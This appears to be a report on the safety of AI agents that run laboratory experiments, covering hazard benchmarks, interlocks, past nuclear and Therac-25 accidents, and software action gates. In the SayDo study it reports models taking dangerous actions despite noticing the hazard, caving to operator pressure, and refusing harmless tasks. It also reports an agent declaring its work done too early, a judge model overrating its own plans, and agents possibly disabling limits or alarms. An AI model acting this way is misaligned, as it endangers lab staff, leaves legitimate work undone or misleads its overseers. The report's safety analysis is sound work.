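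LabSafety Bench tests whether models know about laboratory hazards and can identify them. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The scenarios are the basis for 3,128 open-ended tasks, in which a model must either list the hazards or predict what a particular unsafe action would cause. GPT-4o drafted much of the material, and human experts checked it. o3-mini graded the open-ended answers by counting how many points on the experts' list each one covered.

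The study tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with about 87%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on predicting consequences, with 86%. Listing hazards, the task closest to a real review, was harder, and no model scored above 70%. Models found an average of 70% of the common hazards but only 53% of the problems that result from improper operation, and improper operation caused much of the harm in the criticality record.

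The scoring favoured long answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, came first at listing hazards with 68%, largely because it listed more of them. When the researchers fixed the number of hazards each model could name, the larger GPT-4o did better. In a real review, a long list takes people more time to read. The models also tended to focus on the most dramatic danger. For a scenario with heated flammable solvents, GPT-4o repeatedly listed fire and left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour.

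Giving the models extracts from safety manuals often lowered their scores, apparently because the general advice distracted them from the details of the scenario. This makes it less likely that an agent at a plant like Wood River Junction would be safe just because it had the licence papers, although newer models may make better use of documents.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on photographs from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Its 164 tasks span four levels of risk. At the highest level, the correct response is to refuse, and at the level below, it is to stop and alert someone. Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions and had to name the hazards and write a plan in their own words. The researchers tested more than 30 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude 4 family.

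| | People trained in the field | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 78.5% (o3) |
| Overall safety score on open answers | 87.3% | 53.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Tasks in the two highest risk levels that they underestimated | 5.5% | 22.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Multiple-choice scores predicted the other results poorly. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on those questions, but Claude's overall safety score was almost ten points higher. The models often overlooked transparent glassware. Sun and colleagues also found that an AI judge scored plans too highly. GPT-4o gave its own plans an average score of 78%, but only 33% of them matched what the experts would have done. The figures for people were 88% and 85%. Some plans that didn't match may still have been safe, but the gap is a good reason not to let a model approve its own experiment.

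Both sets of results come from models whose developers have since released better ones. A brief search found no scores on either benchmark for the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do considerably better. Two newer benchmarks test related skills.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on interpreting photographs, instrument readings and records from real experiments and deciding what to do. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.6%. On a subset of 100 questions, five researchers with PhDs averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates 31.0%, while the two best models scored just under 44%. The comparison group was only ten people, but the best models seem to be close to trained chemists at this task. The models' most common errors were misreading the evidence and choosing an action that did not fit it, much as Claude did with the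 foam.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models from late 2026 on eleven simulated tasks, four of them from LabSafety Bench scenarios. Each task combined an ordinary instruction with a hidden danger, such as a request to make a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models faced the same tasks in six settings, from a written question about a robot to direct control of a simulated arm.

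The overall rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in the written setting to 47% with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, caused the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%.

In 73% of the dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the mixture would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its final report. Models may therefore be better at reviewing experiments than at running them safely, which is an argument for separating the two jobs. Spotting the hazard was easier in these tasks than in a real review, where reviewers often have to notice that information is missing. Each task had a single main hazard, and the model always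 received the information that revealed it.

Impatient experimenters would also put pressure on an AI reviewer. In *SayDo*, a simulated operator pushed back when a model refused, first with a reassurance that added no information about the hazard. While controlling a robot, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes but gave in to pressure in 54 more. The two GPT models never gave in across 1,131 episodes. They were also the most cautious with harmless tasks, leaving 20% and 28% of them unfinished when they controlled the robot. People will soon learn to avoid a reviewer that rejects a quarter of safe experiments.

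The best argument for AI review is its speed, because people have less reason to skip a review that takes minutes. The specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 were in a hurry, and the physicist at Sarov had not finished the paperwork. But in both accidents the experts went ahead without a proper review, so a better reviewer would have made no difference unless the experiment physically could not start without its approval.

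Laboratories can therefore sensibly use current models as additional reviewers. A model can compare figures with their source, look for departures from earlier runs and suggest hazards that the team has missed. Where an accident could kill someone, a qualified person should still decide whether to approve the experiment. None of the four benchmarks compares a model's review of a complete plan for a dangerous experiment with what went wrong. The best current models might be better at such reviews than most human reviewers, but a laboratory cannot assume so from the published results.

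### Steps that no reviewer has seen

Even an excellent review covers only the experiment described in the plan. Anthropic says an advantage of its hardware standard is that agents can reason through each step, update settings as they go and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. Each of these abilities can introduce a step that was not in the plan the reviewers approved.

The Department of Energy's process would require a contractor to consider any experiment that the safety analysis does not describe. If an agent tried a new procedure every few minutes, the contractor would have to make a new decision each time. In practice, managers would probably count the whole run as one experiment, so reviewers would have to approve a range of conditions instead of a list of steps. Software can enforce that range, but someone must first establish that every condition in it is safe.

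Reviewers cannot test every possibility. An apparatus with ten settings, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations, not counting the order in which the agent changes them. Reviewers instead look for the worst case within the limits and show that it is safe. This works well when danger increases steadily in one direction, as it often does with temperature or pressure.

A hazard review can fail when the danger lies between two safe points. On 6 September 1968, during tests at the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, a research reactor produced a burst of power about three times as large as it could withstand without damage. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that a moving rod had passed through a position where it had more effect than in its final one, which nobody had recognised. Earlier runs had apparently gone well only because the rod had reached its final position before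 the reaction started. The accident damaged the fuel but did not overexpose anyone. Reviewers who examined only the start and end of the movement would have found nothing wrong, and the record of successful runs would have reassured them.

Laboratories can reduce the problem by separating exploration from routine operation. People can review a fixed script, such as the one Claude wrote to align a laser, like any other procedure. Under the two-machine rule at Sarov in 1963, staff were similarly supposed to measure a new configuration on one machine before using it on the other. An agent could explore in a simulation or on a harmless version of the apparatus. The findings would apply only as far as the test setup behaves like the real apparatus, and a simulation would not have contained the foam unless someone had thought to include it.

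Recovery from a fault is harder to separate in this way, because the agent must respond to a condition the plan did not predict. The apparatus may already be outside its operating limits, and the agent may be wrong about its state. The team that ended the chain reaction at Sarov in 1997 also had to devise its own steps. According to the IAEA, a committee of specialists compared several proposals, tested promising ones on models in a nearby building and calculated how each action would affect the heat and radiation. Even with this preparation, the neutron output temporarily rose about fourfold during the final operation.

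The team could spend almost a week on its review because the reaction had settled at a steady level behind thick concrete walls. An agent that meets an unexpected fault can wait for people to review its next step only if the condition of the apparatus will not get worse in the meantime. Before the run begins, reviewers therefore need to identify the points at which the agent can safely stop and wait.

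## Interlocks and emergency shutdown

An *interlock* enforces a hazard review's bans physically or electrically while the experiment runs. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a proposal for controlling laboratory equipment through a common language, gives the example of centrifuges that will not run with the lid open, whatever command the computer sends.

Laboratories also use software limits, alarms and emergency stops, which fail in different ways even though people tend to call them all safety systems. The table applies each to the chemical vessel that could overheat and explode without cooling.

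| Device | What it does | In the vessel | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Prevents an action until set conditions hold | The heater gets no current until cooling water flows | A working flow switch |
| Software limit | Rejects commands outside a range | A program refuses any target above 80°C | Correct code, a correct limit, and no other route for commands |
| Alarm | Signals a condition to a person | A bell rings at 85°C | Someone who hears it, understands it and acts in time |
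| Emergency stop | Starts a shutdown when someone presses it | A button disconnects the heater | Someone who notices the danger and can reach the button |
| Automatic shutdown | Starts a shutdown without anyone's help | A cut-out disconnects the heater at 90°C | A working sensor, and enough time to act |

An *emergency shutdown*, which nuclear engineers call a *scram*, is a fast action meant to bring apparatus to a safe state. A button or a sensor can start one. *Automated Shut‐down Systems*, a chapter in a handbook on laboratories and pilot plants, explains that automatic shutdowns typically act after the initiating event but before any material escapes. A shutdown must therefore work faster than the accident develops, whereas an interlock can keep the accident from starting.

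Alarms are weaker safeguards than they seem because they need an operator to respond. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts the operator as part of the safety system. Even in a well-designed system, analysts typically assume that the operator will fail to respond correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over training, instructions and alarm design, this might fall to one in a hundred.

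*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a good software limit. The scientist and the agent first agree on a range for every instrument setting, based on what the equipment can sustain rather than its absolute maximum. A fixed program then rejects any proposed experiment that goes outside a range or leaves out a setting. This catches many mistakes before they use any instrument time, but it can't stop a command that bypasses the program.

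According to *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, some instruments enforce their limits internally, while others rely on software on the computer that drives them, and the documentation rarely makes clear which. A laboratory should find out before it lets an agent write its own scripts, since a script that replaces the manufacturer's software could also remove the instrument's only limits.

### Separating protection from control

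A *control system* makes the apparatus do what the experimenter wants. A *protection system* only prevents or stops dangerous conditions, including those the control system creates.

An accident in Idaho on 18 November 1958 shows why engineers keep control and shutdown systems separate. An automatic control system was raising the power of a prototype reactor for an aircraft engine when the power reading began to fall, although the actual power was still rising. Someone had added a filter to the wiring to reduce electronic noise, and it made the detector's signal drop as the radiation increased. Because of the false reading, the control system withdrew the control rods further. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the reactor shut down automatically about 20 seconds later, probably because the heat had melted the wires of some temperature sensors. Every fuel element in the core had partly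 melted, though the staff apparently received negligible doses.

The control system responded to the reading it had exactly as its designers intended. A protection system with its own separately wired detector would probably have stopped the reactor much sooner.

Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* gives two main reasons to keep the safety system separate from the control system. A failed component or a software bug can disable both systems if they share it. If engineers program both in one place, someone changing the controls may also accidentally change a protection. *Safety System*, a text from a US Department of Energy handbook, adds that a protection system should fail safe if it loses power, and that no single failed component should be able to prevent it from acting. The US design criteria for nuclear power plants, which CustomsMobile reproduces, include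 one titled "Separation of Protection and Control Systems".

Separate control and safety systems need more spare parts, training and maintenance than a combined system. Some companies therefore run both programs in one controller and keep them logically separate. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group concerned with functional safety, warns that this makes the programs' independence harder to demonstrate.

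The NRC doesn't require separation everywhere. Its guidance for research reactors and similar facilities assumes that most can pose an acceptably small risk to the public without it. This is reasonable for small installations, but the assumption covers only risk to the public, and a technician standing beside the apparatus may need more protection than the neighbours do.

### A limit in a device driver

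According to QuEra, the Model Hardware Standard enforces its limits in the device driver, independently of the model. But the limits are not separate from the control system, because the driver also carries the agent's commands to the device, according to Anthropic. A single bug could therefore cause the driver to send a wrong command and fail to reject it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also argues that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that users have described the device completely. It calls for certified interlocks in the devices themselves and emergency stops that work independently of the model.

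In safety engineering, a limit set in a driver counts as a software limit within the control system, not as a protection system. If the driver only reports the state of an interlock inside the device, the interlock does provide protection, but it would do so without the driver.

A driver can't protect an instrument from commands that bypass it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, points out that a scientist's notebook or another program may command the same instrument as the agent. It recommends a lock, as close to the instrument as possible, that lets only one of them send commands at a time. Du, Yin and colleagues would treat an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller", put limits in the device or its control layer wherever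 possible, and leave final authority with the existing machine-protection systems and the human operator.

Driver limits are still worth having because software can check whether a combination of eight settings is safe, which is hard to do with a simple switch like one that detects water flow. For much bench equipment, where the worst outcome is a broken part, driver limits may be all that a laboratory needs. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested agents mainly on simulated instruments. It sensibly excluded operations that would have needed safety interlocks in addition to the user's consent, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, which keeps samples extremely cold.

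### Interlocks that people defeated

An interlock works only while it is in place and switched on. Around 1950, a technician at Chalk River in Canada was running a pump that slowly brought a small experimental reactor closer to criticality. The pump was designed to stop unless somebody pressed a button every ten seconds or so. One of two physicists working on top of the reactor asked for a tool. To save time, and against instructions, the technician jammed the button with a chip of wood, took the tool up and became involved in the work there.

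The pump kept running and the reactor went critical. The automatic shutdown worked, and an interlock in its circuit stopped the pump. All three people received more than the permitted quarterly dose, and perhaps more than the annual limit.

The button tested whether the technician was present and measured nothing about the reactor. It would be an even poorer test of an agent, because a script can send a signal every ten seconds indefinitely without any reasoning about its purpose. A sensor that stopped the pump at a fixed level would have worked for a technician or an agent.

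An accident at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow on 15 February 1971 shows the value of the interlock that did stop the pump. A supervisor switched on a similar pump without waiting for the rest of the crew. When a chain reaction began, everyone ran out and the pump kept running. Steam and radiation kept people away from the controls. About 50 bursts of power followed over five to seven minutes, until the electricity went off at a substation. The supervisor and a visiting scientist each received about 1,500 rem to the feet. An emergency stop beside the apparatus is of little use in an accident that drives people from the room.

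On 28 May 1965, staff at White Sands in New Mexico were recalibrating a reactor that produced short bursts of radiation, after replacing the bolts that held it together. For one measurement they wanted a steady power of about one watt, which an interlock prevented. They deliberately bypassed the interlock and began to move a part of the reactor towards a position they believed was safe.

The burst that followed lasted 28 millionths of a second. All the shutdown devices worked, but they were too slow to end it, and the reactor's metal stopped the reaction by expanding as it heated. The burst was only 1.4 times as large as the biggest the staff expected in normal operation. Even so, it snapped the new bolts and threw parts of the reactor up to 15 feet, though nobody received a measurable dose.

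At Sarov on 11 March 1963, the detectors for the automatic shutdown were not operating. The machine's chief and an engineer saw a flash, ran to the control room and pressed the button that separated the machine's parts. McLaughlin and colleagues do not explain why the detectors were off. Staff often switch off equipment for maintenance, so their being off may have seemed unremarkable.

A common safeguard is an interlock that keeps a machine from starting unless its detectors are working. It might not have helped at Sarov, because the two people there were working on the lifting mechanism by hand. A solid block between the moving parts would have protected them more reliably.

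Detectors can also fail to show a dangerous rise while switched on. In the accident at Vinča in Yugoslavia on 15 October 1958, two of three detectors had reached the top of their range and showed a steady reading while the power kept rising. Staff had disconnected the third because it was behaving erratically. The safety rods had no interlock with the instrument that recorded the power, so nothing triggered a shutdown until an experimenter smelled ozone and realised what it meant. Six people received between 205 and 433 rem, and one of them died. A protection system should treat a reading at the top of the scale as a reason to shut down.

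### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing interlocks is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Only eleven of the machines were in use, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, had earlier helped build the Therac-20, in which a computer made an existing machine more convenient to use. The Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and a separate circuit that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, the company relied more on the computer and did not duplicate all of this hardware. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance that the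 computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

The company was slow to suspect the software. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed that this made the machine safer by a factor of 100,000. A software error then caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, and a different software error caused another in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Leveson and Turner credit the machine's users, not the company, with finding the problems.

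The beam was so strong that it saturated the machine's own dose-measuring chambers, which then indicated a low dose instead of a high one. The detectors at Vinča had failed in much the same way.

The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not be relied on to keep the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine safe. Leveson and Turner describe the remedies, which included a hardware circuit that detects an excessive pulse of radiation and stops the beam before the next one. The agency also required an interlock to keep the beam from starting if the turntable that placed equipment in its path was in the wrong position. A regulator who worked on the case wrote that further software errors would be no surprise, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

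The strongest evidence for interlocks comes from comparing the Therac-25 with the Therac-20. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, and it injured nobody. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, though the machines also differed in other ways.

Interlocks can also hide software errors. Because the interlocks on the Therac-20 worked, nobody recognised the error in its software until people had died from the same error in the Therac-25. The software's apparently good record was taken as evidence that it was safe. A laboratory could likewise come to trust an agent whose dangerous commands an interlock had been blocking unnoticed for months. It should therefore record every interlock activation and investigate each one as a failure of the agent, even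 if no harm resulted.

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, but few seem to have followed this advice. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote that software was still often replacing interlocks in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and often controlled the interlocks that remained.

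### Who may disable a protection

The people who defeated these interlocks did so for practical reasons, not as sabotage. The technician at Chalk River wanted to save time, the staff at White Sands needed a measurement, and the chief at Sarov was in charge of the machine. Each could disable the protection, or work without it, on their own authority.

No person or agent should be able to single-handedly disable a protection that restrains their own actions. Greater expertise or seniority is not enough to justify an exception, as the chief's part in the Sarov accident shows.

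An agent might use software to interfere with a protection system by raising a limit that is stopping its work, silencing an alarm, resetting a cut-out or marking a faulty detector as working. It could see any of these as ordinary troubleshooting. A laboratory should therefore keep the protection system's settings on equipment that the agent cannot write to. Telling the agent not to change them is not enough, for the same reason that the instruction at Chalk River was not enough.

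Even a physical limit is weak if the operator chooses it. On 9 April 1953 an operator at Sarov, working alone against the rules, fitted a machine with the wrong mechanical stops, which let its parts come too close together. The machine also lacked a fast shutdown. The investigators concluded that it had no safeguard against negligent operation, and the laboratory dismantled it. An agent that is allowed to edit the limits in a driver's reference file can also choose its own limits, as that operator did.

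There is a case for allowing bypasses, because technicians need them for maintenance, and the staff at White Sands had a legitimate reason to want a steady low power. If a protection makes necessary work impossible, people will bypass it unofficially, which is worse than an official bypass. A good arrangement would require somebody outside the experiment to authorise the bypass, limit how long it lasts and specify what protects people in the meantime. It would also make the bypass obvious to anyone who arrives later. Leveson has reviewed recent safety-critical systems in which operators could turn off alarms with nothing to show that the alarms were off.

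She also recommends that an interface make it easy to reach a safe state and hard to leave one. For an agent, this would mean that it may trigger a shutdown at any time but may not restart the apparatus afterwards. This rule is sound only if the shutdown itself is safe.

### Stopping is an action

A *safe state* is a condition in which the apparatus can be left alone without harm. Switching off the power does not always produce one. In the chemical vessel, cutting all the power would stop the cooling pump as well as the heater, and a reaction that gives off heat would continue. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding.

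Reaching a safe state also involves moving something, such as a rod, a valve or some liquid. During that movement, the system can become more dangerous than it was before, as happened when someone switched off the stirrer at Wood River Junction. At least three shutdowns in the experiments that McLaughlin and colleagues describe caused or probably caused an excursion.

On 1 February 1951, staff at Los Alamos finished a measurement and shut the experiment down as normal, by remote control. Three shutdown devices began to act at once. The fastest lifted one part of the experiment, which briefly swung closer to another part and started a chain reaction. Staff saw a cloud of vapour on their television screen, but nobody received any radiation. The three devices gave less protection than they appeared to, because nobody had worked out what would happen if the fastest took effect before the others.

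At Oak Ridge on 1 February 1956, an operator adding liquid to a tank saw the power begin to rise too quickly and turned a switch to drain the tank. Later tests showed that liquid could keep flowing in for several seconds afterward. The power kept rising, and the operator and the instruments triggered the emergency shutdown almost simultaneously. The shutdown dropped a metal sheet into place, and investigators think the sheet set off waves in the liquid that briefly made the reaction much stronger. The burst threw a lot of liquid out of the tank, but the highest radiation dose was only 0.6 rem.

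The worst of these accidents happened at the Kurchatov Institute on 26 May 1971. An experiment was over, the safety rods were in, and four people had entered the room to look at the apparatus. The supervisor then ordered staff to drain the tank through its emergency valve, which emptied it in 20 to 30 seconds. The valve they had used after earlier experiments took 15 to 20 minutes. The rush of water made a supporting plate sag, the fuel rods shifted, and a chain reaction began. Two people died after doses of about 6,000 and 2,000 rem. The other two received 700 to 800 rem and survived with lasting illness.

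Nothing had required a fast drain, and the designers had never calculated whether the structure could withstand one. Fast shutdowns are still better than slow ones in most emergencies, but a laboratory should test every shutdown it might use, from every condition in which somebody might use it, with nobody in the room. If an agent can choose between several ways of stopping, reviewers need to examine each one as carefully as the experiment itself.

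Using the wrong shutdown can be as harmful as using a badly designed one. On 29 November 1955, staff in Idaho were testing how EBR-I, an early power-generating reactor, behaved without coolant flow. The power reached one megawatt and was rising fast. At the signal to stop, someone mistakenly started the slow, motor-driven control rods instead of the fast shutdown. The correct shutdown followed within two seconds.

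Two seconds mattered because the power was growing exponentially. Its *period*, the time it took to grow by a factor of about 2.7, had fallen to 0.9 seconds. At that rate, the power grows by a factor of 2.7^(2/0.9), or about nine, in two seconds. It peaked at nine to ten megawatts, but the match with this estimate is partly luck, because the slow rods had caused a brief dip. Nearly half the core melted, though nobody received more than a trivial radiation dose.

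An agent with a list of similarly named stop commands could easily choose the wrong one. A laboratory should therefore provide a single emergency command for anything dangerous, which triggers a fixed sequence of actions carried out by a separate device.

The agent also needs to check whether the stop has worked. Du and colleagues note that equipment may have accepted a request even when no reply arrives, and that software should not report an operation as cancelled without confirmation. Under the Department of Energy text, operators should similarly receive feedback that a safety function is complete. Confirmation should come from a measurement of the apparatus, because at Sarov in 1997 the reaction continued for days even though the shutdown device had moved as intended.

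QuEra's laser controller is a good example of how to verify recovery, though in a much less dangerous setting. After a disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and look as if it has recovered. The controller reports success only if one signal shows a stable lock and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength. It failed to recover the laser in five of 700 trials and correctly reported the failure each time.

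### How much time there is

A protection can work only if the total time to detect a problem, decide what to do and complete the action is less than the time before harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose the chemical vessel passes its alarm temperature of 85°C and becomes dangerous at 125°C. If it warms by 2°C a minute, there are 20 minutes to act. An agent that responds in ten seconds has plenty of time, but a technician who needs half an hour to drive in does not. If a runaway reaction heats the vessel by the same 40°C in five seconds, the agent is also too late.

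The accidents and laboratory trials give an idea of the actual times.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Burst at White Sands, 1965 | 0.000028 seconds |
| Burst at Oak Ridge, 1956 | 0.008 seconds |
| Automatic shutdown of Lady Godiva after a burst | About 0.04 seconds |
| Whole excursion at Argonne National Laboratory, 1952, from the start of the operator's action | About 0.6 seconds |
| QuEra's program restoring a laser | 0.9 to 14 seconds |
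| Language-model agent composing a reply | Typically seconds or more |
| Expert restoring the same laser by hand | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Expert called in at night | Longer, because of the drive |

The fastest excursions finish before any mechanical device can move. Lady Godiva, the small reactor at Los Alamos, produced bursts that lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second. Its shutdown took some 400 times as long, so it could not limit the burst, though it helped keep the reactor off afterwards.

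Only *passive design*, which uses the physical properties of the apparatus and doesn't need to detect or respond to danger, can deal with hazards this fast. Lady Godiva's metal expanded as it heated up, which safely ended the reaction in more than a thousand deliberate bursts. Passive design can also mean a vessel too small to hold a dangerous amount, or a wall and enough distance between the apparatus and the nearest person.

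Passive design also has limits, because a mechanism that slows one process does not necessarily slow the others which that process sets off. On 5 November 1962, experimenters in Idaho gave a test reactor a stronger burst of power than in any of their earlier trials. The chain reaction behaved much as they had predicted, and the reactor ended the burst by itself. But the fuel had partly melted, and about 15 milliseconds later a violent pressure surge, probably a steam explosion, destroyed the core.

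When a hazard develops over tenths of a second to a few seconds, automatic protection can usually act in time, but an agent cannot be relied on to do so, and a person can only with luck. At Argonne in June 1952, an operator broke the rules by lifting a control rod out of a reactor that was full of water. The excursion was over about 0.6 seconds after the rod began to move, too quickly for an alarm to have helped the four people exposed. Two of them received well over 100 units of radiation, with each unit close to one rem. An electronic circuit with no moving parts can be faster still, like the one added to the Therac-25, which had to act between one beam pulse and the next.

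An agent can prepare a faster response by writing a program in advance. For example, Claude wrote QuEra's controller, which now runs as a fixed program without the model. But a program that an agent wrote to operate the apparatus is still part of the control system, however quickly it runs. If the agent misunderstood the hazard when it wrote the program, the program will reproduce that error.

The difference in speed also explains why the defeated interlocks had different consequences. At Chalk River the pump raised the power slowly enough for the automatic shutdown to compensate for the missing interlock, while at White Sands the same kind of backup worked but did not affect the burst. For a fast hazard, an interlock that prevents the first dangerous movement may be the only effective active protection, and a laboratory that bypasses it should assume that nothing else will act in time.

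Agents and people on call are suited to handling hazards that take minutes or hours to develop, such as a slow leak, a drifting temperature or a clogging filter. An agent may do better than people at this because it can read every instrument all night. But an agent shouldn't be the only protection against a hazard that could kill someone.

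## Action gates that check each command

An *action gate* is software that checks every command from an agent before it reaches the apparatus, whereas an interlock acts on the apparatus itself, whatever command arrives. The gate can *allow* the command, *block* it (usually with an error message that the agent can use to revise its plan), or *escalate* it, which means holding it until a person decides.

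A gate is part of the control system, like the limits in a device driver, so it cannot replace a hardware interlock. But because it is software, it can apply rules too complicated for a switch, and can apply them before anything moves.

Which hazards a gate can catch depends on the information it receives. The simplest gates examine only the command, so if a vessel has a limit of 80°C, a command to heat it to 70°C passes. A gate that also receives the state of the apparatus could block the same command because the vessel is empty. One that keeps a history could block it because the agent has already heated that sample twice. Both additions can introduce errors, because the state comes from sensors and calculations that can be wrong, and the history omits any command that bypasses the gate.

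A gate that ignores the state of the experiment will miss many unsafe commands. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system for biology experiments. They argue that code alone cannot show whether a command is safe, because safety depends on conditions such as the current liquid height in a well.

### The trapped-ion filter at Duke and Maryland

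The most thoroughly documented gate comes from a trapped-ion experiment that Wang and colleagues described in June 2026. The experiment uses electric fields to hold charged atoms in a vacuum and lasers to control them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own control programs instead of choosing from a library. The team assumed that the agent was not malicious but might reason badly or act on misleading text in a log or an error message, so the protection could not depend on the agent's cooperation.

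All the agent's requests go to a program called the safety filter. The filter forwards a request only if it has issued an authorisation token for the exact contents of that request. Without this rule, an agent could get approval for one script and then run another, perhaps only because it had confused two versions. Each token stops working once its request has run.

For an ordinary script, the filter decides automatically:

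1. It scans the program text for known kinds of misuse.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, where software models stand in for the real devices. This produces a list of every operation the script would perform.
3. It compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device, such as a maximum voltage or radio-frequency power.
4. If every operation is within its limits, it issues a token. If even one is outside, it blocks the whole script.

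The filter blocks by default. When a script uses a device with no limits on file, or when the simulator is unavailable, the filter stops the request and refers it to a person. If it allowed requests by default, a script could use any device missing from the operator's list without review.

The operator must always issue the token for some actions, mainly those that risk irreversible damage. For example, switching off the field that holds the ions loses all of them and means reloading the trap. A token issued by the operator can cover a set number of repeats, and the operator can revoke it at any time. Reusable tokens save the operator from approving each repeat, but the apparatus may have changed by the time the agent uses the token for the last time.

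The team kept the most hazardous equipment away from the agent in two ways. The simulation includes a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, but the operator's filter settings forbid its use, so any script that operates it fails. The oven that supplies the atoms has a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it. The second protection is stronger because an error in the filter settings could let the agent operate the valve but not switch on the oven.

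The filter's verdicts follow from fixed limits and the simulated operations, without a language model. The filter therefore cannot repeat the agent's misreading of a request, as a second model might. It can still give consistently wrong verdicts if the operator enters a wrong limit.

Within these restrictions, the agent wrote the experiment's five calibration programs from short requests and cooled the ions' motion almost to the lowest level that quantum physics allows. It then worked with an operator to cancel magnetic noise from the mains electricity, which was scrambling the ion's quantum state. The correction made the state last for about 1.5 milliseconds instead of about 0.18. The operator had to redirect the agent repeatedly because it kept refining methods that had stopped improving and declared the work finished too early. The filter could not prevent these mistakes, since a script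 can stay within every limit and still run a pointless experiment.

### What 631 approved scripts measure

The team also installed the system on a second trapped-ion apparatus, at the University of Maryland, and tested it on the live control hardware without ions in the trap. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* blocks a safe command, and a *missed hazard* allows a dangerous one. All 631 scripts were legitimate, so the test could detect only false rejections. A gate that approved every command would have had the same perfect score.

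The result is still useful because people bypass protections that obstruct their work, as the technician at Chalk River did with a chip of wood. They would probably soon switch off a filter that often rejected good scripts.

To measure how many hazards the filter missed, the team included many dangerous scripts in a campaign of 1,932. The filter rejected every direct attempt to take a listed device past its limit. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory QLab, makes the broader claim that the filter correctly blocked "every unsafe or disallowed request". The team also found limits to the filter's protection, some of which it accepts by design and others it still has to remove.

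The testers chose the hostile scripts, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the gate would miss a hazard in ordinary use. An agent doing normal work might produce a given kind of dangerous script every day or never. The team plans a long unattended run to find out.

### A limit that tightens near the boundary

The limits in the trapped-ion filter are fixed numbers, but whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the experiment. Heating a vessel by 5°C a second is harmless at room temperature but dangerous just below the point where it explodes. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, handles this with the *control barrier function*, a tool from control theory.

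The function, written *h*, measures how far the apparatus is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a heater with a limit of 200°C, the simplest choice is the remaining margin:

*h* = 200 − *T*

where *T* is the temperature. The gate then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how cautious the gate is. If only the heater affects the temperature, the margin shrinks as fast as the temperature rises, so the gate permits a heating rate of at most *γ*(200 − *T*).

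If *γ* is 0.1 per second, the highest permitted heating rate at 180°C, where the margin is 20°C, is 0.1 × 20 = 2°C per second. If the agent requests 5°C per second, the gate sends 2, the permitted value closest to the request. A request for 1.5 would pass unchanged. Changing a command is not one of the three verdicts, and the gate should report the change, or the agent will misjudge how hot the vessel will get.

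If the agent keeps requesting 5°C per second, the permitted rate keeps falling. The temperature reaches about 192.6°C after ten seconds and 199°C after thirty, then approaches 200°C without crossing it. A fixed limit of 2°C per second would let the vessel reach 200°C in ten seconds and keep heating.

This guarantee depends on an accurate sensor. Suppose the vessel is at 180°C but the thermometer reads 150°C. The gate calculates a margin of 50°C and permits heating at 5°C per second, so the agent's full request passes. If the reading is stuck at 150°C, the vessel crosses 200°C four seconds later and continues to heat. If the thermometer always reads 30°C low, the heating slows, but the vessel levels off near 230°C. In both cases the gate calculates correctly from a wrong reading, so the vessel still needs a cut-out with its own thermometer.

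The gate must also check often enough. If it permits heating at 2°C per second when the vessel is at 180°C and does not check again for 15 seconds, the vessel reaches 210°C.

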